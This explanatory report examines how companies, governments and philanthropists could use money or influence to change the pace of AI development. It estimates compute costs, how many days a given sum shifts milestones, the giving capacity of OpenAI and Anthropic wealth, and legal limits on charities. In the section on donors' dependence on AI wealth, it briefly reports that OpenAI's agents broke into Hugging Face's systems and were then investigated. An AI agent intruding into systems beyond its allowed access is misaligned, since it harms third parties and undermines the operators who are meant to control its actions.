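# How large funders can change the pace of AI development, and how their money can backfire

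## What makes an attempt to change AI timelines capital-intensive?

Attempts to change how fast artificial intelligence (AI) develops differ enormously in cost. A researcher can write an open letter asking AI companies to slow down in a few evenings, for almost no money. Buying a tenth of the world's AI chips for a year would cost a funder tens of billions of dollars. Nvidia, the largest seller of such chips, took in $107.6 billion from its data-centre business in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A tenth of a year's sales at that rate is about $43 billion, before counting other chipmakers or the price increase such a large order would cause.

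A capital-intensive intervention is a deliberate attempt to change the pace or safety of AI development that has little effect without very large spending or comparable influence. Examples include the chip purchase, founding a company to build advanced AI, national research programmes and some political campaigns.

### Basic terms

AI timelines are estimates of when AI systems will reach a given level of capability, such as doing most office work as well as a trained person. The pace of AI development is how fast the capability of the best systems rises. Forecasters try to predict this pace when they estimate timelines, but their estimates can change even when the pace doesn't. For example, a forecaster may shorten her timeline after reading a surprising paper, while laboratories continue to work as they did before. People who talk about "lengthening timelines" by some action nearly always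 mean slowing the pace.

The pace of AI development depends heavily on compute, the processing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train systems at or near the highest existing capability.

Three further terms describe what an intervention achieves. Suppose a foundation pays 100 engineers to leave a frontier developer, and the developer hires 80 replacements. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened with the money and what would have happened without it. In this case, it is the loss of 20 engineers, plus whatever skill the newcomers lack. Replacement is the process by which other buyers, investors or workers fill the gap that an intervention leaves, and here it cancelled most of what the foundation paid for.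 Now suppose that a competitor reads the departures as a sign of weakness and doubles its own research budget, so that AI overall advances faster than before. That is a backfire, an effect opposite to the intervention's aim. Replacement alone can reduce an effect to zero, but reversing the effect takes some further reaction, such as the competitor's.

### Minimum scale and relative size

Some attempts to change AI timelines have a minimum scale, below which most of the money is wasted. A donor who spends half the cost of a frontier system gets a system that customers and rivals can ignore, and a political campaign that falls just short of a majority also achieves little. Safety research, by contrast, can be funded at any scale. A donor with $100,000 can buy a modest amount of it but could not found a frontier developer with the same money.

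The minimum scale is much closer to a true threshold for a new developer or a vote in a legislature than for chips. In a market where every chip has a buyer, even a small purchase leaves somebody waiting, and Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, warns against treating any obstacle that cannot stop AI for good as worthless. For chips, the minimum is better understood as the smallest purchase that causes a noticeable delay lasting longer than the suppliers' response.

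Capital intensity also depends on how large the intervention is relative to what the industry already spends. A $1 billion gift would be among the larger ones in philanthropy, but it equals less than a quarter of one per cent of Nvidia's annual data-centre sales at the latest rate. Those sales grew 110% in a year, so buying a tenth of them would now cost about $43 billion, up from roughly $20 billion twelve months earlier. A fund held in cash over that period shrank by about half relative to the market.

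The same reasoning applies to people. In *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez urged many alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, to work on delaying AI instead. Linch, a commenter, objected. Linch guessed that roughly 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. One more alignment researcher would then increase the work done on alignment by about 1/300. To help alignment as much by delaying AI, that person would have to slow the work on capabilities by 1/300, which means cancelling the work of about 100 people.

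The factor of 100 applies to the average alignment researcher, but Larsen and colleagues believe that a few researchers produce most of the value, perhaps 50 to 100 times as much each as the median one. If the median researcher contributes only a tenth of the average, they would need to cancel the work of ten people, not 100, to do as much good through delay as through alignment research. That is still difficult, and funders face the same difficulty because their money has to shift a much larger flow of money going the other way.

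### When influence takes the place of money

Influence can replace money when the person who has it already controls what has to change, but if others must agree to the change, influence may only get that person a chance to make their case.

Governments have the widest control. *Slowing AI* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) lists bans, export controls, tracking of compute, liability rules, visa vetting and expropriation among the US government's levers. Nvidia's revenue forecast of about $130 billion for its current quarter includes no sales of data-centre chips in China, where US export restrictions remain a serious factor (Fakti.bg, *Nvidia Doubled Its Revenue to $115.8 Billion*). Buying those chips to keep them out of use would be extremely expensive, but a state can restrict them by rule, and most of the cost falls on the seller and the would-be buyers. A White House plan to vet the most advanced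 models before wide release, described in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026), could similarly slow developers that have made no agreement with one another.

A dominant chipmaker has a narrower kind of control. Grace lists sellers' choices alongside purchases as ways to reduce the compute available for AI, and a company in Nvidia's position could in principle ration its customers without buying anything. But it would lose revenue, and it has less freedom to ration than its market share suggests. Nvidia had $390 billion in supply and capacity commitments by the end of October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and obligations of that size require it to sell more chips.

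The head of a frontier developer can slow that developer. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). No outside funder had to pay for the delay. But it binds only Anthropic, where smaller research runs continue and will recover part of the lost time. Rivals may make up more of it. When OpenAI slowed its scaling in August 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted the decision with Meta's acceleration, an example of replacement between companies.

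A founder's fame can win him attention and some pledges from his peers at other companies, but it gives him no power over a rival who declines to slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace its development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed the direction, as ynet reported in *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף*. President Trump dismissed the warnings, and China's state-aligned *Global Times* called the plan a Cold War tactic for holding China back. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, told the companies that if they meant it, they should slow down without asking permission. Hassabis and Amodei had already said in January that they would prefer a slower pace but could not bring it about alone, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. By the end of November Amodei was asking for federal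 law.

### Aims and targets

A funder may want to speed AI up, slow it down or change who leads. Speeding it up may appeal to people concerned about safety as well as to investors. Grace records the argument that faster work now makes later progress smoother and therefore safer. Whatever the aim, the main targets for funding are compute, people, companies, states and public opinion. The table gives an example of each combination of aim and target.

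| Target | To speed up | To slow down | To change who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Build data centres and rent them out below cost | Buy chips and leave them idle | Secure scarce chips for one developer |
| People | Pay to train more AI researchers | Pay researchers to move to other fields | Hire a rival's best staff |
| Companies | Invest in several frontier developers | Buy a developer and stop its training runs | Found or back a safety-minded developer |
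| States | Lobby for a national AI programme | Campaign for a licensing law | Lobby for export controls against a rival country |
| Public opinion | Advertise the benefits of AI | Publicise the dangers | Promote one developer as the trustworthy one |

The columns describe intended effects, but an intervention can easily have effects that belong in another column. Funding a safety-minded developer is meant to change who leads AI development, but the new company also hires researchers and orders chips, and its products may prompt competitors to speed up. Export controls slow one country while improving the relative position of another.

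Grace uses "slowing down" to mean slower progress across the whole field (as would follow from a general fall in funding), moving effort from dangerous lines of research to safer ones, or halting one category of work until there is strong confidence that it is safe. Buying chips mostly slows the whole field, because the buyer can't tell whether the purchase displaces a dangerous training run or a medical one without knowing whose order it displaces.

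### Where the discussion came from

Donors who worried about AI risk avoided trying to slow AI for years. In 2015, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, interviewed Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student and later a prominent alignment researcher. According to the summary, *Paul Christiano, PhD Student, Theory of Computing Group* (2015), he thought faster progress might leave society less prepared, but other considerations offset this and left him highly uncertain about the overall effect. He thought a safety-minded funder who entered the field would probably reduce the risk, even if some of the money sped AI up.

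In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the same organisation in May 2016, Holden Karnofsky was warier of regulation than of progress. He expected government rules at that time to be unhelpful or even counterproductive, since they might slow systems that did much good and posed little danger, or drive research underground or abroad. He also feared that people he funded to study the misuse of AI would have a motive to attract attention, and so bring such rules closer. His argument rested partly on the harmlessness of 2016's AI systems and is dated in that respect, but the worry about research moving abroad still applies.

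There were also social reasons. Two of the largest AI safety teams worked inside DeepMind and OpenAI. In August 2022 the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried an essay in which the blogger Scott Alexander compared the situation to oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties. Alexander asked whether safety advocates should turn hostile to the AI companies, and gave reasons to hesitate, which Grace later summarised: pressure would mostly slow the careful companies and the United States, worldwide coordination looked very hard, and the advocates would lose friends whose goodwill helped keep safety on the agenda.

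Grace wrote her December 2022 essay in reply to this mood. She complained that people who would attempt extraordinarily difficult technical research dismissed slowing AI as too ambitious without much thought, though she did not claim to know that any particular slowdown would work. She pointed out that societies often hold back valuable technologies. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, and countries with little else in common have largely avoided human cloning. The comparison is imperfect, since neither case had an industry the size of today's AI industry pushing for speed, but it is evidence against the idea that a profitable technology always arrives on schedule.

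She also questioned whether AI development is an arms race. In her model of an ordinary arms race, two players choose whether to build weapons. A player loses one unit by building, but one who builds alone takes ten from the other, for a net gain of nine. Each player should then build, whatever the other does. But if any building destroys everything and everybody loses ten units as a result, neither player should build, even when the other does. With a 50% chance of destruction, a lone builder expects to lose one unit, so each player should hold back if the other does. If the other builds, a player expects to lose ten units by holding back and six by building, so it is better to build. Her payoffs imply that each player should always build if the chance of destruction is below 45%, never build if it is above 90%, and copy the other player in between. Grace says she made up the numbers, and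 real governments do not agree on the probability. Still, the model shows why a funder might try to change what developers believe about the danger before trying to outspend them.

The "buying time" essays of the previous month were more practical. Larsen and colleagues proposed that 40 to 60% of alignment researchers work on delay, up from the roughly 20% they thought were doing so. They most valued "end time", the period just before AI systems become dangerous, when they expected safety researchers to be most numerous and to have the best tools. A sequel, *Ways to buy time* (Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen, 2022), suggested conversations with AI researchers, demonstrations of systems misbehaving, joint events and safety standards for developers. It warned that clumsy outreach could discredit the safety community, and that joint events could spread ideas that make AI more capable. Nearly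 everything on its list requires little beyond staff time, and the only sum it mentions is a research prize of up to $100,000.

By 2026 people were openly debating whether to slow AI development, an option Grace had found neglected. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports significant effort towards restraint but rejects the view that technical safety work should give way to it, while *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* favors a lower speed over a complete halt. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that in November even OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a proposal for coordinating a slowdown. The early lists offer much less to a funder with billions to spend. Grace mentions "purchasing compute" in half a line, and Stein-Perlman includes "Buy compute" as a way to raise its short-term price, in a list he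 explicitly does not endorse. Neither estimates what the purchase would cost or how much time it would gain.

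## Who has enough money or influence to change the pace?

Companies that want AI to advance have the most money. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it on data centres and chips, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that has funded AI safety work for about a decade, expects to give away $2 billion across all its causes in 2026, roughly one day of the four companies' planned spending.

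The companies' figures in the table are plans or obligations, while the figure for Anthropic's founders and staff is what they might give each year if they donated a tenth of the value of their pledged shares.

| Actor | Money per year | Lawful uses | Speed | What the owner wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | About $725 billion planned for 2026 by four firms, later raised | Any lawful business purpose | Months to order, years to build | Profit and a leading place in AI |
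| Frontier developers | Tens of billions each; Anthropic owes $69.8 billion within 12 months | Any lawful business purpose | Days to halt a training run, years to leave a contract | To lead in AI, with a stated commitment to safety |
| Venture and sovereign wealth funds | Irregular; one OpenAI round drew $122 billion | Investments within the fund's mandate | Weeks to months | Returns, and for states sometimes influence |
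| Governments | No fixed limit | Whatever the legislature funds | Slow for budgets, faster for orders | Security, growth and public support |
| Coefficient Giving | About $2 billion in 2026 | Mostly charitable purposes | Months | To do the most good per dollar |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Charitable purposes, no political donations | Months, but its main asset is unlisted shares | Advanced AI that benefits everyone |
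| Anthropic's founders and staff | Perhaps $26 billion | Charitable purposes once donated, anything lawful before | Mostly from spring 2027 | Largely undecided |
| Individual donors | Usually tens of millions each | Anything lawful | Days | Often to reduce the risk of a catastrophe |

### Companies, investors and governments

Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It listed on the Nasdaq in November. The offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, of which the company itself sold 956 million (Anthropic, 2026). Together with a $26 billion private sale of shares to companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft, the listing raised about $105 billion. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for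 computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. It could afford a slow year, but it signed those contracts expecting very fast growth.

OpenAI is in a similar position but has larger losses. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September and around $750 billion of computing commitments through the end of the decade, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

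Owning a large part of a developer does not necessarily bring control over it. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $159 billion and Google's at about $149 billion at the listing price, but neither stake carries votes. The seven co-founders together own only about 9% of Anthropic, but they jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, so they could slow the company without spending anything. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to automate its own research. The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is a small exception to that policy.

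Venture and sovereign wealth funds supply much of the developers' capital. Anthropic's earlier backers include the venture firms Sequoia and Lightspeed and Singapore's sovereign fund GIC, according to the investment-services company Allocations. If one such fund refuses to invest for safety reasons, others will usually take its place. The money is harder to replace when investors in general lose interest. In September OpenAI sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Sky News Arabia's *"OpenAI" تواجه صعوبة في إغلاق جولة تمويل بـ20 مليار دولار*, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that OpenAI later cut the target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and still had difficulty closing the round. The investors who held back were worried about the price, not trying to slow AI. OpenAI has $130 billion in hand, so it doesn't need to slow down soon, but a longer shortage of investment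 could slow it more than any charity's budget could.

Governments could outspend everyone else in the table. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, so a chip purchase of $43 billion would be a small part of its budget. So far it has preferred to have companies pay. For the Genesis Mission, a US programme to speed up science with AI, OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD together promised more than $1 billion, while the expected federal contribution was about $100 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* (2026). This one programme is weak evidence of how much Washington would spend if it saw AI as a matter of national survival.

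### The philanthropists

Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has directed about $7 billion since 2014. Most of it came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, expected it to give away $2 billion in 2026. About half of that goes to global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, an increase that Coefficient describes as a one-off, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including AI, farm animal welfare and scientific research. The $36 million grant in TNW's title went to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and is large for its field. At its 2026 rate, Coefficient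 would have to spend more than two decades of giving to buy a tenth of Nvidia's data-centre output for one year.

Coefficient can't grow much on its founders' money either. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a philanthropy research centre, that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would eventually use up their fortune. Other donors contributed over $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, and donors like these would have to fund any large expansion.

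The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that holds 26% of OpenAI, plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, about 0.3% of what its stake would be worth at OpenAI's latest valuation. In May it set aside $250 million to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy. In October it gave $50 million to 163 community nonprofits across the United States (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Its website lists priority programmes that include curing diseases and "AI resilience", meaning technical work to increase AI's benefits and reduce its risks. None of these grants is an attempt to change the pace of AI development. The foundation also appoints OpenAI's board, which probably gives it more influence over the pace than its grants do.

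Anthropic's money reaches philanthropy through three channels. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic adds up to three for each one they give. The company has also put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which it owns outright. The fund may pay for nonprofit grants, direct payments to particular groups and work on the labour market, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

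Individual donors have much less money, but they don't need a committee's approval to spend it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds many AI safety organisations and was also an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. He defends doing both. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave cryptocurrency with a paper value of more than $600 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A gift that large can transform an advocacy group, but it would cover less than a day of the four technology companies' capital spending.

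### How much AI wealth could add

In May 2026, Nan Ransohoff, an executive at the payments company Stripe, published the best-known estimate of the coming money in *The third wave of American philanthropy*. She added up three pools, which total about $370 billion. The first was the OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake in OpenAI, worth about $220 billion at the company's valuation of about $850 billion. The second was about $90 billion from Anthropic's founders, assuming that they held 13% of the $900 billion company and would give away 80% of their stake. The third was $60 billion from Anthropic employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts. If the owners paid out 10% a year, they would add $37 billion, or about 6%, to the roughly $600 billion that Americans already donate annually.

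Both companies' valuations have changed a lot since then. The next table repeats her calculation with later prices. It keeps the foundation's share of OpenAI at 26%, although new investment may have diluted it somewhat. Anthropic's shares first sold at $83 in November and had risen 45%, to about $120, by early December.

| Billions of dollars | Ransohoff, May 2026 | Anthropic at $83, OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | Anthropic at $120, OpenAI at $1.25 trillion |
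|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 220 | 325 | 325 |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | 90 | 112 | 162 |
| Anthropic employees and match | 60 | 66 | 96 |
| Total | 370 | 503 | 583 |
| Yearly giving at 10% | 37 | 50 | 58 |

The Public Benefit Fund, which did not exist in May, would add about $100 billion to the last column. But the founders turned out to own less of Anthropic than Ransohoff assumed. They own about 9%, so their pledge would have been worth about $67 billion at the May valuation. It now exceeds her figure only because Anthropic's valuation has risen so much.

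Much of this movement happened within weeks. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) based its October estimate on the last private share price. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) valued the pledge at $112 billion at the listing price. *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (Teleborsa, 2026) reported that the shares closed below $83 on 24 November, nearly 30% below their first-day peak. They recovered to about $120 by early December. Each $1 change in the share price changes the pledge's value by about $1.35 billion, so the recovery added around $50 billion on paper, about seven times what Coefficient has given away in its whole history.

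The payout rate matters even more than the valuation. Ransohoff thinks 10% is conservative, since foundations pay out 5 to 9% of their assets a year on average and donor-advised funds, the charitable accounts that many individual donors use, pay out 20 to 25%. She notes that the yearly sum could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors worried about AI raised the rate to 15%. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Rob Reich debates the estimate with Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive. Reich suspects it may be far too high, though he allows that it may be far too low. He points out that in earlier waves of new wealth, the rich gave about 1 to 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns to make them give more. At that rate, the $583 billion of early December would produce only $6 to 9 billion a year.

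Reich's rate measures what wealthy people give out of their fortunes, while Ransohoff's measures what they spend from money already meant for charity. Most of the Anthropic founders' shares are still in their own hands, so Reich's lower rate is a reasonable warning about how little of that money they may give each year. The OpenAI Foundation's money already belongs to a charity, yet its planned spending for 2026 is below even Reich's rate. The foundation is young and may speed up, but $37 billion a year is still better read as what these donors could give if they tried hard than as a forecast.

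Only a fraction of the money would go to AI. Berger told Smith that AI wealth might add about $40 billion a year to philanthropy if both companies listed and donors paid out 10%, and compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. If a tenth of that went towards changing the pace of AI, it would be $4 billion a year, about 0.5% of the four technology companies' capital spending. A donor who wanted to spend more would find few organisations able to take it. Ransohoff expects a shortage of good projects to limit giving more than a shortage of money. This may push donors towards capital-intensive interventions such as buying chips, which can absorb $10 billion in a way that funding a few hundred safety researchers cannot.

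### Turning shares into grants

Nearly all of this wealth is in shares that the donors can't yet sell. After Anthropic's listing, most shareholders must wait up to 180 days, until mid-May 2027, though the wait could end sooner, after first-quarter results (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders must wait up to a year, but can sell some of their shares after about 180 days. However, employees could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day, and the founders sold over 23 million shares in the offering itself, according to WLRN's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). At $83 each, those shares brought the founders almost $2 billion. They therefore already have enough cash to fund a large political campaign, though not a frontier developer.

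The OpenAI Foundation may have to wait longer. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but in September Sam Altman ruled one out for 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The company now aims for the first half of 2027, but in late November traders on the prediction market Kalshi put the odds of it officially announcing a listing at about 28% by the end of June and 50% by October.

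Even if OpenAI went public, the foundation couldn't sell as many shares as it liked. To pay out 10% of its stake in cash each year, it would have to sell about $32 billion of OpenAI shares annually, which is more than the company has been trying to raise. Sales that large could push down the price of the remaining shares and would compete with OpenAI's fundraising. The foundation could borrow against its stake or give shares to other charities, but those charities would then face the same problem.

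Many Anthropic employees will give through donor-advised funds. A donor puts shares into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants from the account later. US law sets no deadline for those grants. Donor-advised funds hold over $300 billion and pay out about a quarter of it each year, according to Fortune (2026). That is a higher rate than at most foundations, but the average includes accounts that pay out nothing for years. For someone who thinks the next two or three years are the most valuable time to act, donating shares in 2026 would achieve very little if the grant wasn't made until 2035.

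The founders' pledge is also not binding. Anthropic's prospectus describes the founders' promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time or to whom. A charity that hires staff in expectation of this money is therefore taking a risk.

### What the money may pay for

US law bars charities from giving to political candidates or campaigning for them. The rule covers the OpenAI Foundation, as La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) notes, and it also covers money in donor-advised funds. A public charity may spend a limited part of its budget lobbying for a law, while a private foundation faces a tax that in practice rules out most lobbying. Both may fund research and public education on the same subject. A separate class of advocacy groups can lobby without a fixed limit, but their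 donors get no tax deduction.

A charity could in principle buy chips or shares in an AI developer if it could show that the purchase served its charitable purpose and did not enrich insiders. If it bought chips to keep them idle, its lawyers would have to argue that delaying AI is itself a public benefit.

The ban on charities' political giving does not apply to the Public Benefit Fund because it is a company. However, Anthropic has promised not to use the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations anywhere. The promise doesn't cover Anthropic's other money. Canelakes notes that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. The founders can also spend the unpledged fifth of their shares, worth about $28 billion at the listing price, on anything legal. That fifth may matter more for political interventions than the four-fifths they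 have pledged.

### When donors' wealth depends on AI

TNW argues that funding for independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on the share prices of the companies being scrutinised. If those prices fell, safety organisations would lose money just as the case for checking the companies' work grew stronger. The first claim is sound, at least for the new money, though Coefficient's older money comes mostly from Facebook. Whether the second holds depends on why the prices fall. After a serious accident, funders would have less to spend just when governments were most willing to act. But if prices fell because investors decided that AI was progressing more slowly than they had hoped, there would also be less need to slow it down.

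Even a donor worried about the pace of AI might have reason to hold AI shares, which tend to rise when AI advances quickly. That is when chips and researchers cost most and when the donor would want to spend most. Some philanthropists use the term "mission hedging" for owning an asset that gains value as the problem gets worse.

A foundation that owns AI shares can lose money when a campaign it funds succeeds. Suppose it holds $100 billion of a developer's shares and pays for a campaign for a licensing law. If the law passes and lowers the value of AI companies by 20%, the foundation loses $20 billion, whatever the campaign cost. A very principled board might accept this, but its members could easily persuade themselves that health research was a better use of the money. A foundation could reduce this conflict of interest by selling its AI shares early, but it would then lose the hedge, and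 most of the shares in question cannot be sold yet.

Grantees face a milder version of the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating with two researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Redwood did not depend on the OpenAI Foundation for its large grant, which came from Coefficient. Berger rejects the idea that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation", but Anthropic's staff are among its most likely new donors. If they came to supply most of Coefficient's budget, Redwood would find it harder to investigate Anthropic as independently.

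## How much time does a given sum gain or lose, and what is that time worth?

Money speeds up AI development by paying for staff and compute. Developers use compute to train the models they release, to run experiments to find better training methods, and to serve customers, whose payments fund the training and experiments. A developer can hire researchers within months, usually from another developer. Adding compute takes longer, because it requires factories to make the chips, and buildings and electricity to run them.

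### How long money takes to become compute

In 2025 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated how long developers must wait for compute at different levels of investment.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
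| Build a very large data centre and a power plant | $10 to 30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | About $30 billion | About 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait. Epoch expects this to slow spending too, because few investors will commit hundreds of billions of dollars without knowing the returns. They prefer to see what one project earns before deciding whether to build another ten times larger, so a longer wait delays every later decision. OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion at the time and growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have reached a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch's adjustment for longer waits moved the date to about 2035. Training runs could avoid the slowdown for another year or two if developers gave them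 a larger share of the available compute.

Epoch acknowledges that waits can shrink. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when one to two years is normal, and a determined government could shorten the waits further. Companies have also been less cautious than Epoch expected. OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to buying computing power years ahead of any proven return. Those contracts can't get a chip factory built faster, but they remove some of the pauses between rounds of investment. A five-year delay therefore looks too long, though the physical waits in the table still apply.

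For a funder, these waits postpone the effect of new money without necessarily shrinking it, since everyone else's money waits too.

### A formula for moving the date

Suppose that an AI milestone arrives when the industry's compute reaches a certain level, and that compute multiplies by a factor G every year. An intervention then changes compute by a fraction f, and the change lasts. The industry reaches the milestone earlier by

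**ln(1 + f) / ln(G) years,**

where ln is the natural logarithm. This is the time compute would have needed to grow by a factor of 1 + f on its own. If the intervention removes compute, f is negative and the formula gives a delay.

Adding $10 billion to the $725 billion that the four largest technology companies planned to spend in 2026 gives f = 10/725, or about 0.014. With G = 5, Epoch's figure for the annual growth in frontier developers' training compute, the time gained is 0.0137/1.609, or 0.0085 years, which is about three days. At this rate, each day costs roughly $3.2 billion.

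The choice of G matters a great deal, as the table shows for several sums added to the same base.

| Added spending | G = 5 | G = 2.2 | G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8 hours | 15 hours | 30 hours |
| $10 billion | 3 days | 6 days | 12 days |
| $100 billion | 29 days | 60 days | 116 days |
| $725 billion | 5 months | 11 months | 21 months |

For spending across the whole industry, G = 2.2 is probably a better guess than G = 5, because training runs have grown partly by taking a larger share of existing compute. The last column uses G = 1.5, which corresponds to a quarter of today's growth rate. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. Money moves the date further when growth is slow, because the industry would take longer to reach the same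 level without the money.

The three-day estimate assumes that the change lasts, which requires the funder to keep adding 1.4% as the industry grows. If the industry has five times as much compute next year, the chips that $10 billion bought this year will be only 0.3% of the total, and a milestone at that point will come about 15 hours early.

The $725 billion base is also rough. It includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out many other buyers, and much of the compute it covers will never train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 article titled "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)". If only a fifth of the spending went to frontier research and all of the funder's $10 billion did, f would be 7% and the date would move by about 15 days.

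### Algorithms, supply and rivals

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given performance. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* measures this as a compute-equivalent gain, where a gain of two means the same performance with half the compute. If algorithms improve regardless of how much compute researchers have, the extra chips supply a smaller part of each year's progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. With G = 5, effective compute then grows 17.5-fold a year, and the $10 billion moves the date by less than two days. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a round figure of tenfold a year for compute and algorithms together, which gives just over two days.

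But researchers need compute to find better algorithms. In the model Whitfill and colleagues use, compute for experiments is the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding 1.4% to compute also improves the algorithms. In the long run, the extra compute and the better algorithms together restore the original three days. The answer therefore depends on whether a lack of compute or a lack of ideas is holding researchers back.

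A single good idea can matter more than a very large sum. Epoch quotes Amodei as saying that frontier developers regularly find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and very occasionally 10x. Even a 1.2x gain saves the developer that finds it about six weeks at G = 5. Such discoveries are already part of the normal trend, so to change the date, a funder would have to cause an extra one or prevent one that would otherwise have happened.

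Limited supply reduces the effect of new money. When chipmakers have sold everything they can make, an extra buyer mostly raises prices and takes chips from someone else, so one developer gains compute while the industry's total hardly changes. Epoch's May articles include an estimate that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Still, supply can rise quickly. Broadcom, which helps make Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI.

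Replacement shrinks f. If it cancels 80% of an intervention's effect, a three-day shift becomes 15 hours. A backfire changes the sign of f. If a funder takes $10 billion of compute off the market and alarmed rivals respond by adding $15 billion, the milestone comes sooner.

### The dispute over ChatGPT

A much larger estimate for the same sum comes from an argument in early 2023. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his earlier work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. OpenAI had used RLHF to build ChatGPT, and critics thought the method had sped up AI development by making AI more profitable.

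In the comments under Christiano's post, a critic whom Christiano calls Oliver argued that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He guessed that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of it to RLHF. Christiano found the number unreasonable. He replied that the public had been underestimating language models and would have noticed its mistake soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He thought it made more sense to ask how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long.

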